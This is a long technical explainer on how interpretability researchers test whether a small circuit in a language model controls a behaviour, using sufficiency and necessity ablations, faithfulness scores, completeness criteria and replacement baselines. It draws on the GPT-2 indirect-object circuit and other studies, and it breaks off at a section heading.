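# How to decide whether a small sparse circuit controls a model behaviour: sufficiency and necessity ablations and their pitfalls

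## What it means to say that a small circuit controls a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the parts inside a neural network to explain how it computes its output. Much of the work concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's internal parts that, according to the researchers who chose it, produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Circuits are appealing because they are usually small, and a person can study a few dozen parts but hardly a whole language model.

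Researchers usually test whether a circuit controls a behaviour by disabling parts of the model. In a sufficiency test, they disable everything except the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. In a necessity test, they disable only the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. Neither test is hard to run, but the results are harder to interpret, partly because "this circuit controls that behaviour" can mean at least four different things.

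### A transformer as a graph of parts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. GPT-2 small, a transformer OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Interpretability researchers still use it often because it runs on a laptop.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in GPT-2 small) for each token's position. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer in turn adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this growing sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since the layers exchange information through it and it does no computing itself.

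Two kinds of part work on the stream. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's, so that the vector at the end of a sentence can come to hold something about a name near its start. An MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, a bank of simple units called neurons) transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block. Every part deals with the stream in the same way: it reads from the stream, does its computation, and adds the result back. After the last layer, the stream is therefore a plain sum,

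$$h_{12} = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{12} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector, $a_k$ is what the heads of layer $k$ added and $m_k$ is what its MLP block added. From the vector at the last position the model computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability of coming next.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a head in a late layer reads a vector that contains a separate term from every earlier head and MLP block. It can respond to any of them directly, however many layers lie between. This lets us draw the model as a graph in which each part is a node, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the second can read the first one's output. Elhage and colleagues call the strength of an edge its "virtual weights", and compute it by multiplying the earlier node's output weights by the later node's input weights. Miller,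 Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that interfering with a node changes what every later node receives, while interfering with an edge changes what just one later node receives.

The drawing leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), treats this step as a fixed multiplier for any one input, which is only roughly true once someone starts removing parts. The drawing also leaves open how finely to divide the model, so "one per cent of the model" can mean a handful of parts or several thousand. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied models of a few billion parameters that contain between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 nodes when each neuron is counted separately.

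### The indirect-object circuit

Researchers often return to an example from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to explain one simple language skill of GPT-2 small from end to end. The group was based mainly at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory. Given a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model continues with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something. It is slightly difficult because both names appear in the prompt and the wrong one appears twice.

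Wang and colleagues measured the skill by logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts and was positive on 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". But the measure ignores every other word, and the right name received only 49% of the probability on average. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, required GPT-2 small to produce the name, and it did so on 79.7% of 300 prompts of this type. A circuit that accounts for the logit difference therefore accounts for the model's choice between two names, which is only part of completing the sentence.

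To ablate, or disable, a part of a model, researchers run the model and replace the part's output, called its activation, with a value that carries no information about the input. The replacement may be zero, an average, or the activation from another prompt, and the choice matters more than one would expect. A circuit's complement is everything in the model outside the circuit. Running "the circuit alone" means running the whole model with the complement ablated.

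Replacement values often come from a corrupted prompt, a near-copy of the original (the clean prompt) changed so that the answer differs or disappears. Miller and colleagues give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so there is no right answer, but the grammar is intact. Overwriting a head's activation with its value on this prompt removes information about which name occurred twice but keeps the information that one person is buying flowers for another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that such an experiment detects only the parts that handle the difference between the two prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it will find parts that distinguish the two people but miss any part that represents the fact that the answer should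 be a country.

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by working backwards. They looked first for heads that directly affected the output, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on towards the input. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes. Three of the classes do the main work:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend back to the first, and write into the stream that the name has occurred before.
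- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repetition in a second way. Negative name mover heads make the model less likely to give the right answer, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why. Backup name mover heads normally do little of the copying, but they take it over when researchers ablate the ordinary name mover heads.

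With the other heads ablated, the circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, but they are enough only when the MLP blocks also work. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP blocks in this test. In a separate test, they ablated every MLP block after the first, and the model could no longer do the task.

### Four claims in one word

Suppose somebody now says that these heads control the choice of name. The statement could be any of the following.

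| Claim | What it says | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The circuit's activity goes along with the behaviour | Record activations on many prompts and compare them with the output |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is enough for the behaviour | Ablate the complement |
| Necessity | The behaviour fails without the circuit | Ablate the circuit |
| Mechanism | In the intact model, the circuit does what the explanation says it does | Derive from the explanation what particular changes to the prompt or the activations should do, then make them |

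Papers often switch between these meanings. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half can be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings. Verbs like "encodes" and "mediates" imply causal claims that the experiment may not support.

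Correlation is the weakest of the four, and it can mislead. Moghadasi and Ghaderi studied what distinguishes the prompts on which GPT-2 small gets the indirect object wrong. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a large set of more readable features, they found one feature that was about 56 times stronger on failures than on successes. The feature was labelled "cryptographic keys" and fired almost exclusively when the object being given was "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of those prompts, compared with 7.5% of the others. Removing the feature did not fix the failures, even though the correlation suggested that it was disrupting the computation. Accuracy on the keys prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

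Sufficiency and necessity both require intervention, but neither implies the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with two nodes, A and B, that each copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if A or B is 1. If we keep A and ablate B to zero, the output is still always right, so A is sufficient. If we ablate A and keep B, the output is also always right, so A is not necessary. If we change the rule so that the output is 1 only when A and B are both 1, ablating A makes the output wrong whenever the input is 1, so A is necessary. It is not sufficient, because A alone cannot produce a 1.

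Heimersheim and Nanda note that both patterns occur in real transformers. The pattern is "and" when a later head depends on an earlier one, and "or" when a backup can take over. In an example of "or" from the indirect-object circuit, the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at the same time.

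Joshi and colleagues set a higher bar for necessity than the usual test does. They treat necessity as the claim that the output on a particular prompt would have been different without the circuit. An average over many prompts does not establish this, and the experimenter must also specify what stays fixed when the circuit is removed. The experimenter can rerun the same prompt without the circuit, but has to decide whether the backup heads may respond during the rerun, and the answer depends on that choice.

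The mechanism claim needs more than all of this. Imagine a set of test prompts in which the right name always happens to come second. A group of heads that merely copied the second name would be active whenever the model answered correctly, would suffice with everything else ablated, and would be missed if someone took it out. An explanation that credited those heads with spotting the repeated name would pass all three tests and be false. (Wang and colleagues used both name orders, which rules out this particular mistake.)

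*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how replacing part of an activation can change the output even when the model does not normally use that part to represent the concept being studied. Such an effect reveals little about how the unmodified model works. More than one circuit can also pass the tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) ran an automated search repeatedly on a simple copying task in five models and obtained 75 circuits. Many had different edges, but the paper's tests found no difference in the computation they carried out. A circuit found this way is therefore better described as "a circuit for this task" than as "the circuit".

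Evidence for a mechanism comes from predictions that a rival explanation would not make. In the toy example with A or B, the accounts "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" all reproduce the output perfectly. But if A is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the real model outputs 1, while the account that leaves A out predicts 0. Wang and colleagues made similar checks. If name movers copy names, passing a name through the head's weights should raise the logit of that same name. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, and under 20% of the time for an average head.

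They also tested the proposed mechanism with prompts designed to make it fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding the name that occurs twice, then mentioning Mary a second time should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of prompts on which the model scored the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John gave 0.4%. This is good evidence that repetition matters, but weaker evidence for the full circuit, because on these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis had not covered.

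### What people want to do with the answer

A wrong verdict on whether a circuit controls a behaviour matters because people want to act on circuits. Different uses depend on different claims about the circuit.

One use is to edit a model by finding the parts responsible for a false belief or a dangerous skill and changing only those. This relies on the circuit being necessary, since a backup could otherwise restore what the edit removed, and on the circuit not being used for other tasks. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks often fail the second condition, because ablating one task's circuit harms other tasks about as much as ablating their own circuits does. Barez and colleagues add that even correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

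Monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of trouble, such as deception, can rely on correlation as long as the correlation holds. But it could easily fail to hold. The keys feature, for example, was the strongest marker of failure in just one of five runs that differed only in the random seed used to generate the prompts.

Vouching for a model requires the strongest claim, the mechanism claim, because it means making a promise about inputs that nobody has tried. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines what happens when a circuit explanation is used as evidence in a regulatory filing. It varies seven choices in the analysis, each of them defensible, and finds that the evidence does not hold up when those choices change.

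## How sufficiency and necessity are tested and scored

Both tests compare an ordinary run of the model with a run in which the experimenter overwrites some of the activations. Miller and colleagues write the sufficiency test in the notation of causal inference, where $do(a = \tilde{a})$ means that the experimenter sets an activation $a$ to the value $\tilde{a}$ instead of letting the model compute it. For a model $M$, a circuit $C$ and a prompt $x$, the output of the circuit alone is

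$$M_C(x) = M\big(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a}) \text{ for every } a \notin C\big).$$

The necessity test overwrites the opposite set of activations:

$$M_{\setminus C}(x) = M\big(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a}) \text{ for every } a \in C\big).$$

The experimenter collects and stores the replacement values before the test run. During the run, the experimenter overwrites the chosen parts of the model with these values. Every other part computes as usual from its inputs, which the replacements may have changed.

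In the sufficiency test, a circuit of 26 heads with everything else ablated reads a residual stream full of replacement values, so its heads may produce activations that they never produce in the intact model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion. The test therefore measures what the circuit can do under these altered conditions.

### Four designs

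An experimenter can start from a clean prompt and destroy information, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, or start from a corrupted prompt and restore clean information, which they call denoising. Either can be done to the circuit or to its complement, which gives four possible experiments.

| Prompt | Intervention | Result if the circuit claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the complement (sufficiency test) | The behaviour stays |
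| Clean | Ablate the circuit (necessity test) | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit's clean activations | The behaviour appears |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement's clean activations | The behaviour stays absent |

Ablating the complement on a clean prompt and restoring the circuit on a corrupted prompt both combine clean information in the circuit with corrupted information in the rest of the model. But restoring the circuit lets the complement contribute in two ways that ablating the complement prevents. The stored clean activations come from an intact run, so they already include whatever the complement contributed in earlier layers. Complement parts in later layers can also receive the restored values and pass them on.

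In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, restoring activations and ablating the rest of the model give different results. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in its first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Suppose someone claims that the neuron alone is the circuit. Restoring the neuron's clean activation on a corrupted prompt of two random words brings back "Prize", so the claim passes. If everything except the neuron is ablated on the clean prompt, the neuron's input comes from random words, so it does not respond and the claim fails. The claim should fail, because the neuron cannot produce "Prize" without the head. A claimed circuit can pass the restoration test by covering one cross-section of the real circuit, but it must include the whole circuit to pass the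 sufficiency test.

The two designs that test necessity can also give different results for the same circuit when the model has a backup for it. When the experimenter ablates the circuit on a clean prompt, the complement recomputes, so the backup can take over and make the circuit look unnecessary. When they restore the complement on a corrupted prompt, they fix it at its values from an intact run, in which the backup was idle, so the circuit can look necessary.

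Miller and colleagues compared the designs of seven earlier studies. Four ablated everything outside the circuit on clean prompts, and three restored clean activations on corrupted prompts. No two used exactly the same method, and none of the seven designs is the necessity test.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post from a series on choosing between rival circuits, tested all four designs on a toy network. Several circuits got perfect scores when their own activations were swapped, in either direction. Only the two designs that swap the complement's activations separated these circuits, and even then, versions of the best-scoring set of nodes with different edges tied. The post also uses "sufficiency" for restoring the circuit and "independence" for ablating the complement, so readers may need to check which experiment each paper ran before comparing scores.

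### Turning the runs into a score

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output on the task. To put a number on it, the experimenter picks a metric $m$, such as the average logit difference, and measures it for the full model, for the circuit alone, and for the model with everything ablated. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the score as

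$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. The empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. Putting $m(M \setminus C)$, the metric after ablating the circuit, in place of $m(C)$ gives the share of the behaviour that remains without the circuit.

Take a model whose logit difference is 4.0. With everything ablated it is 0.5, with only the circuit running it is 3.3, and with only the circuit ablated it is 1.2. Then

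$$\frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = 80\% \text{ recovered}, \qquad \frac{1.2 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = 20\% \text{ remaining}.$$

Leaving out the baseline changes the recovered share only slightly, to 3.3/4.0 = 82.5%. But it raises the remaining share from 20% to 1.2/4.0 = 30%, so the circuit looks noticeably less necessary than it is. An empty circuit would appear to recover 12.5%.

The 87% that Wang and colleagues report for the indirect-object circuit is a plain ratio of this kind. Omitting the baseline probably made little difference here, because with every head ablated the model has no information favouring either name, and the logit difference should average about zero.

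Papers also use different baselines. Marks and colleagues set every part to its average activation, so the model keeps general information about the task and loses only what is specific to the prompt. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) uses the score on the corrupted prompt. If the corrupted prompt reverses the right answer, that score might be −4.0, and a circuit that reaches 3.3 has then recovered 7.3 of the 8.0 points between the corrupted-prompt and full-model scores, or 91%. The same paper reports necessity as the share lost rather than the share remaining, so the removal result in the example above would appear as 80%. It calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85%, a threshold taken from earlier work.

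Some scores also include the contribution of components outside the circuit. Marks and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, a very small open language model, and measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards. They did this because the earliest layers mostly detect particular words, and the words in the test prompts may differ from those used to find the circuit. This is reasonable, but it means the score measures the circuit plus the complete first two layers.

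### What to measure

The formula works with many metrics, and each is blind to something.

| Metric | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | The right answer's logit minus a stated wrong answer's | All other tokens, and whether the right answer rose or the wrong one fell |
| Accuracy | Whether the top answer is right | Any effect too small to change the top answer |
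| Probability | The chance of the right answer | Effects where the chance is already near 0 or 1, and whether a part favours this name or names in general |
| KL divergence | The difference between two complete next-token distributions | Which of the differences matter for the task |

When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most. Because the residual stream is a sum, a part of the model tends to shift the logit difference by about the same amount whatever the other parts do. Its effect on probability depends on the starting probability, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

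Logit difference can overstate recovery when the experimenter restores activations on a corrupted prompt. Suppose the difference is −4.0 on the corrupted prompt and 4.0 on the clean one. An intervention that merely scrambles the model, leaving both answers equally likely, brings the difference to 0. The formula converts this to 50% recovery, even though no information about the right answer has returned. The experimenter can detect this by looking at the two logits separately.

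A circuit can have high accuracy without reproducing the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 two-choice questions right, and a circuit gets all 100 right. The circuit disagrees with the model on all ten errors, so it cannot explain any of them. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores the circuit against the model's own choice, separately for prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

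KL divergence compares the full model's probability $p_M(t)$ for every token $t$ with the circuit's probability $p_C(t)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_t p_M(t) \log \frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)}.$$

This metric is zero when the circuit and the full model have identical output distributions, and it grows with any difference between them. A circuit therefore cannot score better than the full model. But it can score badly for failing to match the full model's probabilities on words unrelated to the task.

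Geng and colleagues tested whether circuits with better KL scores also match the model's answers more often. They compared pairs of equally large circuits for the same task on 100 unseen prompts. The circuits came from four automated search methods and covered four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score matched the model's answers less often. Scoring by logit difference or probability difference also produced such reversals.

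They acknowledge that some disagreement is to be expected, because a tiny change near a tie can flip an answer while hardly affecting KL. Their reference measurement also came from an ablation run. But when they selected 100 persistent reversals and restored some signals from the intact model to the circuits, the preference switched to the better circuit in 96 of them. The changes to the rest of the model therefore explain at least part of the problem, and a difference of a few points in faithfulness is a poor reason to choose one circuit over another.

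A match on a single prompt is even weaker evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit and a model can compute very different functions that happen to agree on one input. Adding more of the model's edges to the circuit can then worsen the score on that input while bringing the circuit's overall function closer to the model's.

### Scores far from 100%

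Published faithfulness scores can be far from 1. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M chooses a verb after a phrase like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". Their nodes were sparse autoencoder features and error terms for what the features fail to capture. They kept only the 86 nodes with the largest effects so that people could label each one, and this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21.

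Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied sentences that are ambiguous partway through. "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if the bill is the subject of a new clause. They measured how strongly the model preferred one continuation over the other. In Pythia-70M, their circuit of 65 features for this kind of sentence had a faithfulness of 3.48, while a circuit of 155 features for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song" scored 0.20. In Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, the scores were 0.23 and 0.07 respectively.

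A score of 0.20 suggests that most of the mechanism is missing. A score of 3.48 is odder because it means the circuit has a much stronger preference than the full model. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit left out many features that favour the other reading. When they lowered the threshold to include more features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, but getting close took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2b.

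A circuit can score perfectly on both sufficiency and necessity and still be incomplete if parts of the model oppose the behaviour. Suppose some parts add 8 to the logit difference and others subtract 4, for a total of 4. A circuit with all the supporting parts and none of the opposing ones scores 200%, which visibly signals a problem. A circuit with half the supporting parts and none of the opposing ones scores 4/4, or 100%. Ablating that circuit leaves 4 − 4 = 0, so it also passes the necessity test perfectly, even though it lacks half of what supports the behaviour and everything that opposes it. Only ablating separate pieces of the complement would reveal that they cancel out. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how to judge circuits with negative parts as an unsolved problem.

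A circuit with a poor faithfulness score can still contain parts that affect the behaviour. Hanna and Mueller changed the features they had identified in Pythia-70M and tested the model on almost 16,000 ambiguous sentences. The model's preferred reading reversed, while changing the same number of random features had little effect. The identified features therefore influence which reading the model prefers, but they do not produce that preference by themselves.

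### Parallel and joint paths

Scores make the earlier "or" and "and" examples more informative. Suppose a model has two paths, P and Q, and its logit difference is 4 when the behaviour is present and 0 when it is absent. Somebody claims that P is the circuit.

If the paths are parallel (the "or" case), running P alone and ablating P both give 4, so P is sufficient but unnecessary. If they are joint (the "and" case), both runs give 0, so P is necessary but insufficient.

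*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a third arrangement, in which each path contributes its own share.

| How P and Q combine | Recovered with P alone | Remaining without P | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel (either is enough) | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| Joint (both are needed) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Additive (each contributes half) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

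The last column is a useful check on real results. If parts only add up, the share recovered and the share remaining always sum to 100%, however the experimenter divides the model, provided that both tests use the same replacement values and baseline. A sum well above 100% points to redundancy, and a sum well below it points to joint dependence. The worked example, with 80% and 20%, is what additive parts would give. (In a large circuit the two effects can offset each other, so a sum of 100% does not prove that the parts are additive.)

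The arrangement also determines which parts a search will find. Most methods for discovering circuits ablate one part at a time on a clean prompt and keep the parts whose ablation changes the result. This finds both P and Q when the paths are joint, but neither when they are parallel. Restoring one part at a time on a corrupted prompt finds both when the paths are parallel and neither when they are joint.

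Chen and colleagues use this to classify edges. They label an edge joint if only noising finds it, parallel if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. They tried this on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, removing either one or two edges into the same node. Removing two joint edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single parallel edge had little effect, but this is nearly true by definition, because an edge is labelled parallel only if noising fails to find it. The two searches also need to return about the same number of edges, or additive edges get the wrong label.

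### Two meanings of completeness

Parallel paths are the reason Wang and colleagues were not satisfied with faithfulness. A circuit that contains only P is perfectly faithful and leaves out half of what the model uses. They therefore added a criterion called completeness. Writing $F$ for the average logit difference, they require that for every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

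$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. In words, if the experimenter ablates any selection of the circuit's parts, the circuit alone and the full model should be left with about the same performance. For the circuit that contains only P, choosing $K = \{P\}$ leaves an empty circuit with a score of 0 and a full model with a score of 4, so the circuit is plainly incomplete.

Both basic tests are special cases of the formula. When $K$ is empty, the formula compares the circuit with the full model, which is the faithfulness test. When $K$ is the whole circuit, it compares the baseline with the model minus the circuit, which is the necessity test. In the worked example, the necessity test gives |0.5 − 1.2| = 0.7.

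The cases in between are much harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores. A greedy search, which built up $K$ one node at a time to maximize the score, found subsets scoring up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

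A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative name mover heads, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. Faithfulness therefore gives no reason to prefer the larger circuit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but when a greedy search chose which heads to remove, both circuits failed about equally badly.

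Many later papers instead use "completeness" to mean how much of the behaviour survives when the circuit is removed. Marks and colleagues define it as the faithfulness of the circuit's complement, which should ideally be 0. *RelP* (2025) describes an ideal circuit as one with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) aims for "low completeness", a phrase that wrongly suggests a defect. "Share remaining" would be a clearer name for this measure. Chen and colleagues also remove the circuit to test completeness, but they measure how far the output then is from the full model's, so a high number is good. They prefer removal to the 2022 version, which is unreliable when too few subsets are sampled.

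Like faithfulness, the removal test can miss part of a mechanism. When P and Q are joint, a circuit that contains only P passes perfectly, because removing P is enough to eliminate the behaviour. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs only one edge from each parallel arrangement, and that the smallest circuit with the best possible removal score needs only one edge from each joint arrangement. A search that rewards small circuits and optimises only one of these scores will therefore tend to discard real parts of the mechanism.

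Wang and colleagues' third criterion, minimality, guards against parts that do nothing. For every node $v$ in the circuit there must be some set $K$ of other circuit nodes for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. If a circuit contains both parallel paths, removing a node of P changes nothing until Q is gone too. All 26 heads passed, but the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value, with a $K$ picked to bring out its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that most circuit papers do not claim to have found the smallest circuit at all.

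### Causes that ablation misses

Most interpretability experiments assume a counterfactual theory of causation, on which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies the standard philosophical objections to this theory, including the problem of parallel paths, and shows how each could mislead a search for circuits.

An effect is overdetermined when it has two or more causes that would each have been enough to produce it. If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it, then by the counterfactual test neither rock broke it. In a network, two neurons might each push a third close to its maximum. Ablating either one then changes very little, and a search that tests them one by one discards both. Narrow prompts can also make neurons look redundant. A neuron that responds to geographical terms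 and another that responds to political terms might both promote country names. If every test prompt contains both kinds of term, ablating one neuron may have little effect because the other is still active.

In preemption, one rock breaks a bottle that a second rock would have broken if the first had missed. Backup heads fit this description. Ablation reveals the first cause but not the second, which the experimenter can find by ablating the first and searching again.

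The third problem is that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they duck, but they do not survive because of the boulder. Likewise, ablating a node can barely change the output even when that node strongly affects a second node that strongly affects the output.

Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, which can continue a numbered list. The published circuit contained a feature for "the next number" that no other node fed into. Mueller found the missing steps by measuring effects on that feature instead of on the output. Features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

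Mueller recommends pairing each ablation with the opposite intervention, switching the part on when it is inactive to see whether the behaviour appears. This would detect either of two parallel paths without testing every combination of parts, which is impossible. It is unclear how much ablation misses in practice. At the time of writing, Mueller knew of preemption in large language models but of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination, and thought that several causes of one effect usually just add up.

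### Reading the two results together

The two tests give four possible outcomes.

| | Ablating the circuit removes the behaviour | Ablating the circuit leaves the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit alone keeps the behaviour | The circuit is enough, and nothing outside it can stand in for it under this ablation | The circuit is one of at least two routes to the behaviour |
| The circuit alone loses the behaviour | The behaviour depends on the circuit together with something outside it, or the ablation damaged the model in general | Neither test supports the claim |

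Real scores are fractions, so the experimenter should set thresholds in advance for placing a circuit in the table. The circuit in the worked example just misses the top row under the 85% rule, even though it accounts for most of the behaviour. Reporting both percentages avoids this problem.

People hope for the top-left outcome, but the complete model also achieves it, with perfect scores on both tests, so the result is only interesting if the circuit is small. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the parts is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Joshi and colleagues add that ablating a circuit establishes the effect of that particular intervention, not that the behaviour is located only in that circuit. A circuit can also pass both tests while its complement contains opposing parts that cancel out.

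In the top-right case, the circuit can produce the behaviour, but the model still shows the behaviour when the circuit is disabled. A sensible next step is to ablate the circuit and search the rest of the model for what still produces the behaviour.

In the bottom-left case, the researcher should look for the missing partners, and should also ablate the same number of random parts of the same type to see whether the damage is specific to the circuit. The circuit may also have failed when run alone because its surroundings were altered. Adding parts back to it one group at a time can help distinguish these explanations.

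A circuit can fail both tests, the bottom-right outcome, and still help produce the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour occurs if A and B are both active, or if a backup D is. A fails the sufficiency test because it cannot produce the behaviour alone, and it fails the necessity test because D takes over when A is ablated. Even so, A and B may together produce the behaviour in every ordinary run.

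## Choosing which parts to remove and what to put in their place

To run a sufficiency or necessity test, an experimenter must decide what counts as one part of the model and what value to replace it with. Researchers have made these decisions in many ways, and a circuit that passes under one combination can fail under another. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* therefore evaluates a circuit together with a stated replacement rule. Readers need to know both to interpret the resulting faithfulness score.

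### How finely to divide the model

Most circuit studies divide a transformer into attention heads and MLP blocks. This keeps the number of parts manageable, but an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and keeping the block means keeping all of them. Li and Subramani compared circuits made of heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of single neurons. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of nodes with the highest estimated effect, then checked what share of those nodes recurred in at least half of the prompts. The median share was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but only 3.9% for single neurons. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, though, because the coarser circuits consist largely of the same MLP blocks whatever the task.

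Researchers can also divide an attention head. A head compares a query from the position it writes to with a key at each position it can read. This comparison determines where the head attends, and the head then copies values from those positions. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found that keys and values can carry different information within the same heads. They gave models a list of example sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, followed by a new sentence to label.

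One experiment swapped the two labels throughout the prompt and copied activations at the label tokens from the swapped prompt into the original run. In the eight heads of Qwen3-4B that read the labels most sharply, the values shifted the answer by 2.16 nats towards the other label, while the keys shifted it by 0.56 nats in the opposite direction. (A nat is a factor of about 2.7 in the odds.) Another experiment left the labels alone and replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite kind. The keys of the same heads then shifted the answer by 0.55 nats in the expected direction, and the values shifted it by 0.10 nats in the opposite direction. Testing keys and values separately shows that the values carry the label and the keys carry the kind of sentence, whereas testing whole heads would have shown only that these eight heads matter.

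However, naming individual parts is not always useful. About twenty heads in the middle layers write information about the kind of sentence into the label tokens, and ablating six specific heads did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers. The whole group shares this function, so a circuit that included only those six would misrepresent how it is carried out.

Below the level of MLP blocks, the usual choice is between neurons and the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. Many researchers adopted learned features because they expected neuron circuits to be too large to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces much of that expectation to earlier comparisons that treated the entries of an MLP block's output vector as its neurons. The block first computes one activation per neuron, then mixes these activations into the output vector,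 which it adds to the residual stream. Using the activations instead made circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect scores on both the sufficiency and the necessity test, and circuits of learned features were no longer smaller than neuron circuits.

The same pattern appeared in two Gemma 2 models. Neurons also have the advantage of being actual parts of the model, whereas learned features come with error terms that nobody can interpret. The figure of 200 may not be directly comparable with other circuit sizes, because the study counts one neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

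### Nodes, edges and token positions

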